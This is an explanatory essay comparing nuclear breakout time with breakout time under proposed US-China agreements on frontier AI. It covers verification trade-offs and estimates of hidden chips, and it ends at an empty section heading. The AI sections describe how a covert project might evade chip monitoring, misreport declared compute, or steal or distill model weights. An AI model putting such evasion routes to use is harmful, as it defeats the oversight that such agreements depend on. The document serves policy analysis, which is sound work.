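# Breakout time for AI capabilities and the relative cost of false alarms and missed violations

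## What are breakout time, false alarms and missed violations?

Breakout time is the time a party to an agreement needs to get from its permitted position to a specified dangerous one, once it starts violating the agreement. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the dangerous position is usually having enough material for one bomb. Researchers now ask a similar question about possible agreements to restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems: how soon would it matter if one side cheated in secret? Nobody has tested such an agreement, whereas nuclear arms control has decades of practice and numbers that anyone can check.

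A country monitoring another's compliance with an agreement can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a finding that a party has violated the agreement when it has complied. A missed violation is one that the country never detects, or detects too late to respond to. Breakout time affects both errors because it limits how long the country can collect evidence before it must decide whether a violation has occurred.

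### Working out a nuclear breakout time

The calculation starts with an amount of material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235 (U-235), and a standard weapon needs about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which it can't rule out that a state could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium this is 25 kg of U-235, or about 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that this is a planning figure, though people often mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb. Such figures vary between agencies. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kg and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg.

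Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which account for both how much uranium is processed and how far it is enriched. Simon Henderson's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, published by the Washington Institute, uses figures from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. Making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 170.42 SWU if the waste still contains 0.4% U-235. One significant quantity therefore takes about 4,730 SWU.

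Then one divides by what the machines can do:

breakout time = (kilograms needed × SWU per kilogram) ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, produces about 1 SWU a year. With the 5,060 IR-1s Iran could run under the 2015 deal, breakout would take 0.94 years, or a little over eleven months.

That holds for a state starting from natural uranium. One that has already enriched some of its stock has done much of the work in advance, and the time falls steeply:

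| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one significant quantity | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 170.42 | about 4,730 | 11.2 months |
| Reactor-grade (3.67%) | 63.29 | about 1,760 | 4.2 months |
| 19.75% | 17.70 | about 490 | 1.2 months |

The lower rows assume that the state has enough starting material. Making one significant quantity from 3.67% uranium takes about 1,130 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. The deal let Iran keep 300 kg, about a quarter of the amount needed for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* gives the same fraction. If Iran used up that quarter first and made the rest from natural uranium, the enrichment work needed would drop to about 3,940 SWU. At 1 SWU a year each, 5,060 centrifuges would finish in a little over nine months. At 0.75 SWU a year each, they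 would need twelve and a half months.

So changing one uncertain input moves the result by three months. Both performance figures are realistic. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wrote in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Washington Institute, March 2015) that the IR-1 had actually performed at 0.75 to 1 SWU.

### How the 2015 deal aimed at one year

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. By then Iran had installed about 19,500 centrifuges, roughly half of them running, and held more than seven tons of reactor-grade gas. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. A US official said in a briefing, which the United States Institute of Peace reproduced, that the president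 had directed the negotiators to get at least one year of breakout time for ten years.

The deal lengthened Iran's breakout time by limiting the inputs to the calculation. Under its first annex, which the EU's diplomatic service published as *Nuclear-related measures*, Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, it could not enrich beyond 3.67%, do any enrichment at Fordow, its second plant, or stockpile more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* described the result as an increase from two or three months to "12 months or more".

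Heinonen argued for a year because the breakout time has to cover both detecting a violation and getting Iran back into compliance. If Iran enriched openly at a declared plant, inspectors would know within about two weeks. If it hid what it was doing, they would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyze, and a second set to confirm the first would take about another month. Arguments over what counts as a breach could add many more months.

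Iran's breakout time might have been shorter than the official estimate of one year. Iran dismantled its surplus centrifuges but kept them in storage, and the Belfer Center thought it plausible that Iran could have them all running again within 45 days. The official estimate also relied on the IR-1 centrifuge's observed performance and on the plant's existing layout, which Iran had not designed for making weapons-grade uranium. Some experts outside government argued that better machine performance and rearranged piping could shorten the estimate by a few months. From the deal's eleventh year, Iran could bring in better centrifuges, and the breakout time would shrink again.

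### What the number leaves out

Once Iran had a significant quantity of enriched gas, it would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble it with the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. Former US officials thought this might take about a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for the weapon. A single bomb of an untested design is a poor deterrent, so a state that took the risk would probably want several, which would take longer.

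Secret sites are the more serious gap, because they make the real warning time shorter than the calculated one. The calculation covers declared plants and known stocks. But the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* reports that US intelligence agencies judged Iran more likely to use undeclared facilities ("sneak-out") if it did decide to build a weapon. By that judgment, the figure that negotiators fought over measured the less likely route. Heinonen described a mixed route, in which Iran makes reactor-grade gas at a known plant and finishes the job at a small hidden one, and limits on declared stocks still help there. They do little against an entirely separate secret chain, from mine to centrifuge, where warning depends on inspectors and intelligence. By Heinonen's account, nobody immediately detected the Iraqi and Libyan programs, and Syria's reactor came as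 something of a surprise.

The number also carries no information about intentions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and from May 2019 Iran began to exceed its limits. By late February 2020 the estimate stood at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6, according to Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*. Yet Iran told the IAEA about its steps in advance, and the US State Department assessed in 2020 that Iran was not doing the key work of designing a weapon. Iran's breakout time had fallen by more than half without any sign of a decision to break out. (All these figures long predate the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026.)

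Critics have also attacked the whole idea of a clock. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) called breakout time "convenient shorthand" with little meaning in a real attempt, since one bomb's worth of uranium would not be much of an achievement. The Arms Control Association complained that estimates often rest on worst cases and that people quote them without agreeing on the assumptions. It also complained that estimates create the impression that someone must stop a state before it has its first significant quantity. That impression can serve as an argument for a military strike, which might push the state towards the bomb.

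Comparing two estimates confirms the complaint about false precision. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* gives at least 2.3 months for 6,104 IR-1s (Iran's total under the deal, including idle machines) to make one bomb's worth from reactor-grade uranium. Garwin's figures, at 1 SWU per machine, give about 3.5 months. The answer depends on how well the machines work, how many will break and how much U-235 to leave in the waste, and analysts can differ on each.

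The practical reply is that negotiators have to decide how many centrifuges are too many, and they can't base a treaty on "fewer". A breakout estimate combines centrifuges, stocks and enrichment levels into a single quantity, so that negotiators can trade one against another, and it gives governments a time frame for stepping in. This seems right, but an estimate is much more reliable as a comparison than as a deadline. Applying the same method to conditions before and after the deal gives a four- to sixfold increase in breakout time, and many of the doubtful assumptions affect both figures. Even Iran could not have relied on the estimate as a deadline, since it had never made weapons-grade uranium and could not know what would go wrong.

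### Finding a violation in time

Inspectors use the same reasoning to decide how often to visit. The IAEA estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of material, which is the time a state would need to turn it into finished metal parts for a bomb if everything else were ready. It then sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion. The goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

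| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The match is only approximate. In the first row, a state could have its metal parts ready weeks before the goal's time limit. The IAEA also accepts longer intervals in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material. Cost matters too. Moore points out that if the IAEA halved its significant quantity for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at member states' expense.

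The best-known standard for verifying treaties between nuclear powers comes from Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan. He presented it to the Senate while defending the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* gives the full wording, along with Secretary of State James Baker's 1992 addition that monitoring should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

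A treaty can pass Nitze's test even if some violations go undetected. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, notes that no treaty is fully verifiable. Nitze admitted to the senators that the Soviet Union could hide some missiles in its vast territory, but said it could not flight-test them and so would trust them less every year (*INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). Hiding a weapon can make it less useful, though how much less varies a lot between technologies.

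Whether a violation is "militarily significant" depends on how many weapons countries already have. *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009), which discusses a proposed ban on producing bomb material, gives the example of China secretly amassing material for 30 weapons on top of an arsenal of 200 to 300. Ford thought this would not entirely upend the strategic balance. For a country with no weapons, material for one or two is significant. In a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, a violator would reach the threshold almost at once. Nitze's test allows less time when a smaller violation would be significant.

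### The four outcomes of a compliance judgment

Monitoring produces data, and somebody then has to decide what the data mean. Woolf describes this step as more political than technical. The treaty text may be unclear about what it forbids, some of the evidence will stay ambiguous, and leaders have to judge all the same. Reduced to a yes or a no, the judgment has four possible outcomes:

| | The party has violated the agreement | The party has complied |
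|---|---|---|
| **The other side declares a violation** | Correct accusation | False alarm |
| **The other side declares none** | Missed violation | Correct clearance |

A violation that the other side declares too late to answer also counts as missed.

With a fixed body of evidence, it is impossible to reduce both false alarms and missed violations. Nuclear accounting illustrates why. Inspectors at a plant compare the uranium that should be there with the uranium they measure. Because measurements are never exact, a small shortfall sometimes appears even when nobody has taken anything, so the inspectors have to choose how large a shortfall should set off an alarm. The IAEA usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit the number of discrepancies its staff must investigate.

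Take an invented plant where the measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 kg of U-235, and suppose that the state may have diverted 25 kg, one significant quantity:

| Shortfall that sets off the alarm | Chance of a false alarm if nothing is missing | Chance of missing a 25 kg diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 16.4 kg | 5% | 20% |
| 23.3 kg | 1% | 43% |
| 30.9 kg | 0.1% | 72% |

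Every row uses the same measurements and changes only the threshold for raising an alarm. An honest plant will sometimes show a shortfall of 20 kg, and so will a plant that has lost 25 kg, so any threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm in the first case will miss the loss in the second. Satellite photographs and spies' reports involve the same trade-off, though nobody can calculate the percentages as precisely for them.

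Better evidence lets the inspectors keep both false alarms and missed violations rare. If they halve their measurement error to 5 kg and set the alarm at 15.5 kg, they have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 3% chance of missing the diversion.

Something like this happened with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests. The United States estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, with a correction for geological differences between the Soviet and American test sites. In 1987 its agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably cheated, and Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. According to Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on the question, the correction was much too small and the process was politicized. In 1988 the two governments allowed measurements at the Soviet site, and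 in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge.

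## What would breakout time mean for an AI agreement?

In an agreement on frontier AI, breakout time would mean the same thing as in nuclear arms control, except that the dangerous endpoint would be a specified AI capability instead of a stock of bomb material. Estimating it is much harder, partly because there is no AI treaty yet whose limits could serve as the starting point.

### Where negotiations stand

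As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the training of frontier models. At a summit in Washington in September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made a far more modest agreement to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, though CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the summit had brought "no major breakthroughs". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is four sentences long and doesn't mention limits on training.

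The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue should include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents reached an understanding about weapons. As Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Neither country has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

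The presidents disagreed on wider rules. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology kept under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips and export controls also continues. In the week of the meeting, Washington again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

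The detailed proposals come from outside government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and restrict research into better algorithms. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, the two countries reach a different deal in 2029, delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public.

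Company leaders have asked for something looser. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning deliberately slowing how fast the best models improve, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin likened their position to a prisoner's dilemma, since no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Governments need the same assurance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes three complementary ways to provide it, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, but the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

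### What an estimate has to assume

An AI breakout time has no meaning until somebody has fixed a starting point, an end point and the resources of the violator.

The starting point is the models, chips and research that the agreement lets a party keep. Two agreements with the same limit on new training can therefore give a violator quite different starting points. If companies may keep using their best existing models and improving their algorithms, a violator begins with strong AI assistants and researchers who are still in practice. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop algorithm research as well as new training. The starting point can also change while the rules stay the same. Better algorithms and data keep making models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable, so a limit agreed this year permits a more capable model next year.

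The violator's resources depend mostly on whether it cheats openly or in secret. A government could expel the monitors and use every declared data center for training. It would then have all the computing power in the country, but the other side would know on the first day. It could instead run a covert project on hidden chips, which would be slower but might go unnoticed for a long time. Iran faced the same choice between using its declared plants and attempting a covert "sneak-out". Each country therefore has at least two breakout times, and quoting one without specifying the route is likely to mislead. *AI 2040* includes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", which would presumably deter open cheating, since the violator's data centers would be known targets, but would do less to deter a project on hidden chips.

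### Four possible end points

In the nuclear case nearly everyone counts to the same place, one bomb's worth of material. Writers on AI have at least four candidates.

**Overtaking a paused leader.** If one country pauses and another carries on, catch-up time matters first. This is how long the trailing country needs to reach the leader's level. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Analysts can estimate catch-up time better than any of the other quantities here, because they can test released models and compare them. But a country could overtake a paused leader and still be far from building anything dangerous, so catch-up time doesn't measure danger. And if both sides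 pause at the same level, catch-up time is zero, since any advance puts the violator ahead.

**Automated AI research** is the end point at which AI systems can do the work of AI researchers without people. Scher and colleagues want to stop short of it because it might start a feedback loop in which AI systems produce substantially superhuman successors within "months or a few years". That makes it a sensible place to end the count, since estimates of the time remaining get much worse beyond it. But it isn't clearly defined. Models already do part of the research, and experts could argue for a long time about whether a laboratory had automated the rest.

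**Enabling mass-casualty attacks.** A model might help someone with little training to make and release a dangerous virus. This doesn't require a lead over anyone, and may not require great general ability. A violating state that wants biological weapons can hire biologists, so the greater danger is probably that a model reaches people who can't, through theft or public release. Permitted models may also already be close to this end point. Martin described an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get help from its model Claude with research that could aid in building bioweapons. These attempts don't show that the model was much use. But if permitted models can already give serious help, the breakout time to this end point is zero, and limits on new training wouldn't lengthen it.

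**A decisive advantage** is a lead so large that the other parties can no longer stop its holder from imposing its will. It comes last because the violator has to build the AI and then turn it into military or economic power, much as Iran would have had to turn enriched gas into a working weapon. It also depends on how far behind the rivals are, so the same system might be decisive against rivals who have obeyed a pause for five years but not against those who are a month behind. Whether any AI lead would have this effect is disputed.

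The answers that people have published, or that follow from what they have published, are far apart:

| End point | Time needed | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a paused leader | About 6 months if only the United States pauses (Scher and colleagues) | The gap between the parties when the pause begins |
| Automated AI research | 1–2 years at the current pace (a September 2026 proposal, discussed below) | The models, chips and algorithms that the agreement permits |
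| Enabling mass-casualty attacks | Possibly none | What people can already do with existing models |
| Decisive advantage | The time to automated research, plus "months or a few years", plus the time to put the AI to use | How far behind the other parties are, and how they react |

These are all guesses about companies working in the open with all their chips. A covert project would have fewer resources.

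Two governments could sign the same agreement but measure breakout time to different end points. A government that fears being overtaken would want to hear about a violation within weeks. One that mainly fears people losing control of AI might think it had a year or more. Their different end points would then lead them to disagree about how much evidence to wait for, although they would appear to disagree about how fast AI progresses.

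### How far chips resemble uranium

The case for borrowing from nuclear arms control depends on hardware. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a single German company, Zeiss, supplies the optics. In this respect chips are easier to control than centrifuges, for which Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers can all provide parts. Scher and colleagues therefore base verification on chips. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them.

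The bottleneck may loosen if China builds its own chip supply chain. Bessent told reporters that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to do this. He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. An agreement would still be possible with a separate Chinese supply chain, but inspectors would have to monitor Chinese factories as well as Western exports.

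The comparison runs into more serious trouble when one tries to do the arithmetic. The nearest equivalent of the centrifuge formula is:

training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per chip per day)

The bottom half is fairly well known. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and at 40% of that rate it manages roughly 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A thousand of them would therefore reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about 29 days. But that is only the time needed to break the rule. The time needed to reach something dangerous depends on the top half, and there is no agreed significant quantity to put there. Scher and colleagues say plainly that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They chose a low limit because of that ignorance, and existing models such as DeepSeek-R1 already exceed it by a factor of about four.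 Here is what the same 10,000 chips would need under different assumptions:

| Training assumed to be dangerous | Time with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 7.9 years |

Nuclear agencies disagree by a factor of two about the significant quantity of plutonium, and a hundredfold disagreement about the equivalent quantity for AI is hard to rule out. The formula also covers only the final training run, though the experiments before it may take much of a project's time and chips.

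AI progress can also speed itself up. Every kilogram of uranium takes the same work if it starts at the same level of enrichment, which is why advocates of the nuclear comparison sometimes describe uranium as the simple case. A permitted stock of reactor-grade uranium shortens breakout time because it needs less further enrichment, but it doesn't make the centrifuges spin faster. A permitted AI model also leaves the violator with less to do, and it can help the violator work faster.

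As a hypothetical example of the size of this effect, suppose the last stretch before a dangerous capability consists of three equal steps, and the first takes twelve months. The pace could stay constant, or each step could make the next twice as fast.

| Permitted ceiling | Breakout time at constant pace | Breakout time if each step halves the next |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps below danger | 36 months | 21 months |
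| Two steps below | 24 months | 9 months |
| One step below | 12 months | 3 months |

If AI progress accelerates itself, a capability limit that seems well below the dangerous level can leave very little warning. Whether real progress speeds up this much is uncertain, because new ideas may get harder to find and experiments still need chips.

Chips already in lawful use pose a different problem. Iran could put most of its centrifuges in storage without much harm to its economy, but no large economy could do the same with its AI chips, which run services that companies and the public use every day. Inspectors would have to let the chips run and check what they were doing, starting with whether they were training a new model or only running an old one. Chips can also be reused. A kilogram of uranium can go into only one bomb, but the same chips can serve customers one month and train a forbidden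 model the next.

Finally, anyone who has the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the methods can copy them, whereas enriched uranium has to be produced. The weights of a frontier model fit on a few storage drives, and a thief who takes them can start from that model within an afternoon. A rival can also reproduce much of a model's capability by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Nuclear designs have spread as well, but whoever received them still had to build the plant and enrich the uranium. Chips still limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, but they limit it less because the owner has already done the most expensive training.

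### A pause defined by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal, written in some haste before the Washington summit, would define an AI pause by breakout time on the grounds that AI progress is self-accelerating. Other designs would freeze companies where they are, draw a line at dangerous capabilities, or cap chips and training runs. The proposal's objection to these is that a harmless level of capability can still be too close to a dangerous one. It would instead set the ceiling low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, meaning either AI that improves itself with no human help or AI that makes biological attacks possible.

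The author wants slow institutions to have one actual year to react, but sets the target at two to three years because the estimate is uncertain. If planners overestimate breakout time by a factor of three, a three-year target still leaves one year, while a one-year target leaves four months.

Meeting the target would require deleting some existing models. The author guesses that developers are only one to two years from fully self-improving AI, and would therefore delete the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Tighter limits on chips could replace some of the deletion, since allowing a stronger model with N chips might give the same breakout time as allowing a weaker one with 2N. The limits would also change in response to new developments. If somebody published a method that made training 20% more efficient, the overseeing body could order the deletion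 of the strongest permitted model. If somebody released a powerful model for anyone to download, the body could reduce the number of chips that each party may hold.

The central idea seems right. An agreement that relies on catching violators has to leave enough time to catch them, and a rule about capability or training scale doesn't guarantee that time by itself. The numbers are weaker. Two years, the lower end of the target, fails the proposal's own test because an error by a factor of three would reduce it to eight months, which is less than the one-year minimum. That minimum is arbitrary, as the author admits. Olli Heinonen could defend a year for Iran by adding up the weeks needed for sampling, confirmation and argument, but the proposal contains no similar calculation for AI.

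Deletion would also add less time than it might appear to. It can't set anyone back further than the best models that are already free to download, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the frontier. Adding that to one to two years gives a breakout time of roughly 18 to 32 months, so the low end misses the two-year target even if every deletion succeeds. The real number could be higher, because one to two years is a guess about whole companies working at full speed, and a covert team would have fewer chips. It could also be lower, because the engineers who built a deleted model would remember how and could presumably rebuild it faster. Other forecasters wouldn't accept the starting figure of one to two years. *AI 2040* puts smarter-than-human AI between one and ten years away.

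Mixing up end points causes a further problem, because the same step can lengthen the time to one and shorten the time to another. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and delete their best models to match the Chinese ones. An American violator would then need longer to reach self-improving AI, as would a Chinese violator that had hoped to steal or distill the American models. But the catch-up time would fall to zero, and any advance by either side would put that side in front. A government that cares most about its lead would see this as a loss of safety.

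It is also unclear how anyone would verify a deletion. Inspectors could weigh Iran's enriched uranium, but no similar measurement would show that every copy of a file is gone, and one hidden copy would defeat the purpose of deleting the rest. An honest party could hardly prove that no copy survived, so a false alarm would be very difficult to clear up.

The movable ceiling is justified but would be hard to work under. Iran knew its limits years ahead, and they were due to loosen. An AI ceiling would have to tighten at short notice when someone outside the agreement published a discovery, so a company's model could become forbidden overnight. Scher and colleagues also let the parties change the thresholds, and keep the governing council small so that it can act quickly. But the council would begin with only the United States and China as members, and each could suspect the other of skewing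 its estimate of breakout time to favor its own companies. In the Iran deal, six powers limited one weaker state, whereas this agreement would have the two strongest powers limiting each other. They would have less to argue about if they agreed in advance which events trigger which cuts.

All of this depends on how wrong the estimate of breakout time is likely to be. To guarantee one year of breakout time, planners have to multiply that year by the largest plausible error. If the estimate could be off by a factor of three, they have to aim for three years, which means deleting a few models. An error factor of ten would raise the target to ten years, which would probably require a ceiling that neither government would accept.

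## How quickly could a covert AI project break out?

A covert project's breakout time depends on how many hidden chips it has, which models and methods it starts from, who works on it, and how much AI speeds up the research. Nobody has measured any of these for a real covert project. The most detailed modelling comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the US and China make a deal, called Plan A, that lets AI progress continue slowly under joint monitoring. The group estimates that a covert project under this deal would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but under other reasonable assumptions, a project could reach a dangerous capability within two years.

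### How many chips could stay hidden

A member of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The researcher assumed that the parties would track chips aggressively, and admitted that nobody knows the real figure.

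*AI 2040* includes a branch in which China attempts a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, the top of that range. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research. The covert project would have 0.25% of the world's AI computing power, or 0.5% of what everyone else uses for research.

People close to the project have published larger shares. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives a teammate's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, has inspectors finding 98.5% of existing chips and missing 1.5%. With the scenario's 2029 total, the estimates compare like this:

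| Estimate | Share of world total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher, low end | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| MIRI researcher, high end, and the *AI 2040* branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median for a competent Chinese project | 0.5% | 1 million |
| Chips that inspectors would miss, per Astral Codex Ten | 1.5% | 3 million |

The estimate in the last row may be too high, because the 1.5% could be a share of China's chips rather than the world's. In that case, it would match the scenario's 500,000 if China held a sixth of the world total. Even without that row, the highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest.

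*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. That number is near the top of the MIRI researcher's range. But a treaty would put inspectors inside Chinese data centers, which the export controls didn't do, and smuggling a chip into a country is easier than running it there for years without anyone noticing. Still, the figures suggest that inspectors would start with a poor count of China's chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

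A violator could also misuse chips that it has declared. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies report how much computing power they spend on making models more capable. They think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. On a declared stock of 10 million H100-equivalents, a 6% error would be 600,000, which is more than the whole hidden stock in *AI 2040*. Small percentages also matter more as the world builds more chips. Finding all but 500,000 means accounting for 99.75% of a total of 200 million, but 99.975% of a total of 2 billion.

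A reader of *AI 2040* pointed out that most hidden chips would probably break after about five years of use, which would hurt a project that couldn't replace them. The MIRI researcher also expects failures to shrink the hidden stock, but knows of no good estimate of how fast. If five years is about right, a project that needed fifteen years and had no new supply of chips would be very unlikely ever to break out.

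### What the hidden chips could train

Even the low estimates may be enough for the final training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year used at most 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less, including training after the initial run. A reply to the post noted that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

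A run of 10^26 FLOP would take six days on 500,000 chips, compared with nine and a half months on 10,000. A covert project at the top of the range that knew what to run could therefore complete a run of that size about once a week.

A project that first had to find the right design and mix of data by experiment would take much longer than six days. A project can skip that work if the methods are public. backslashN made this point about Plan A, which makes AI research public on the assumption that monitors will watch every cluster large enough to exploit it. If a frontier model needs only 10^26 FLOP, hidden clusters may already be large enough to exploit that research.

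### Leaks of models and methods

The agreement itself partly determines how much a covert project can borrow. Plan A accepts a lot of leakage in return for letting outside researchers and rival governments see what companies are doing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares this with two more secretive arrangements:

| Arrangement | Algorithm and data progress that leaks | Progress in model weights that leaks | Total usable by a covert project |
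|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and algorithms are public | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Isolated auditors pass on safety information | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Almost nothing leaves the isolated group | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from computing power spent on training, and that a thief who steals the weights gets the benefit of that computing power. In the first row, half of 67% plus half of 10% gives about 38%. The post labels the first two columns inconsistently, as shares "defended", but the totals only work if the columns are read as above. These figures are one co-author's estimates and aren't based on experiments.

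The table matters only while the permitted companies are still making progress. The full halt that Scher and colleagues want would be safer in this respect, because there would be little new to leak and a covert project would have to rely on what existed when the agreement began. Plan A would limit the problem differently, by getting most of its permitted progress from more chips, which governments can guard more easily than ideas.

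Weights are a harder case because a single theft can matter a great deal. Plan A has companies pause in the mid-2030s, when their models are at about the level of top human geniuses. A project that stole such a model would skip years of work and gain research assistants at that level. In a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026, *Plan A*) treats as unsolved both whether anyone could tell early on that weight theft is preventable and how much capability a rival could gain by distillation.

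### How many people it would take

Human expertise used to be an obvious limit on a covert project. The MIRI researcher's post quotes estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical. The researcher's gut estimate was that algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate if the top 500 people stopped working on it. A covert project could recruit some of them, but each recruit is another person who might reveal it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists this risk among the common objections to the idea that such a project could stay secret, along with the difficulty of hiding the computing power and energy it would need.

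This limit is getting weaker. When the MIRI researcher wrote the post, AI systems did not seem good enough to drive AI research, and the researcher warned that verification would become harder if that changed. The evidence from Anthropic shows that it has begun to change. A project that can hand its coding and much of its experimental work to AI needs fewer people, which lowers the risk of a leak. But it also needs chips to run the AI doing that work, in addition to chips for experiments.

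### How much AI already speeds up AI research

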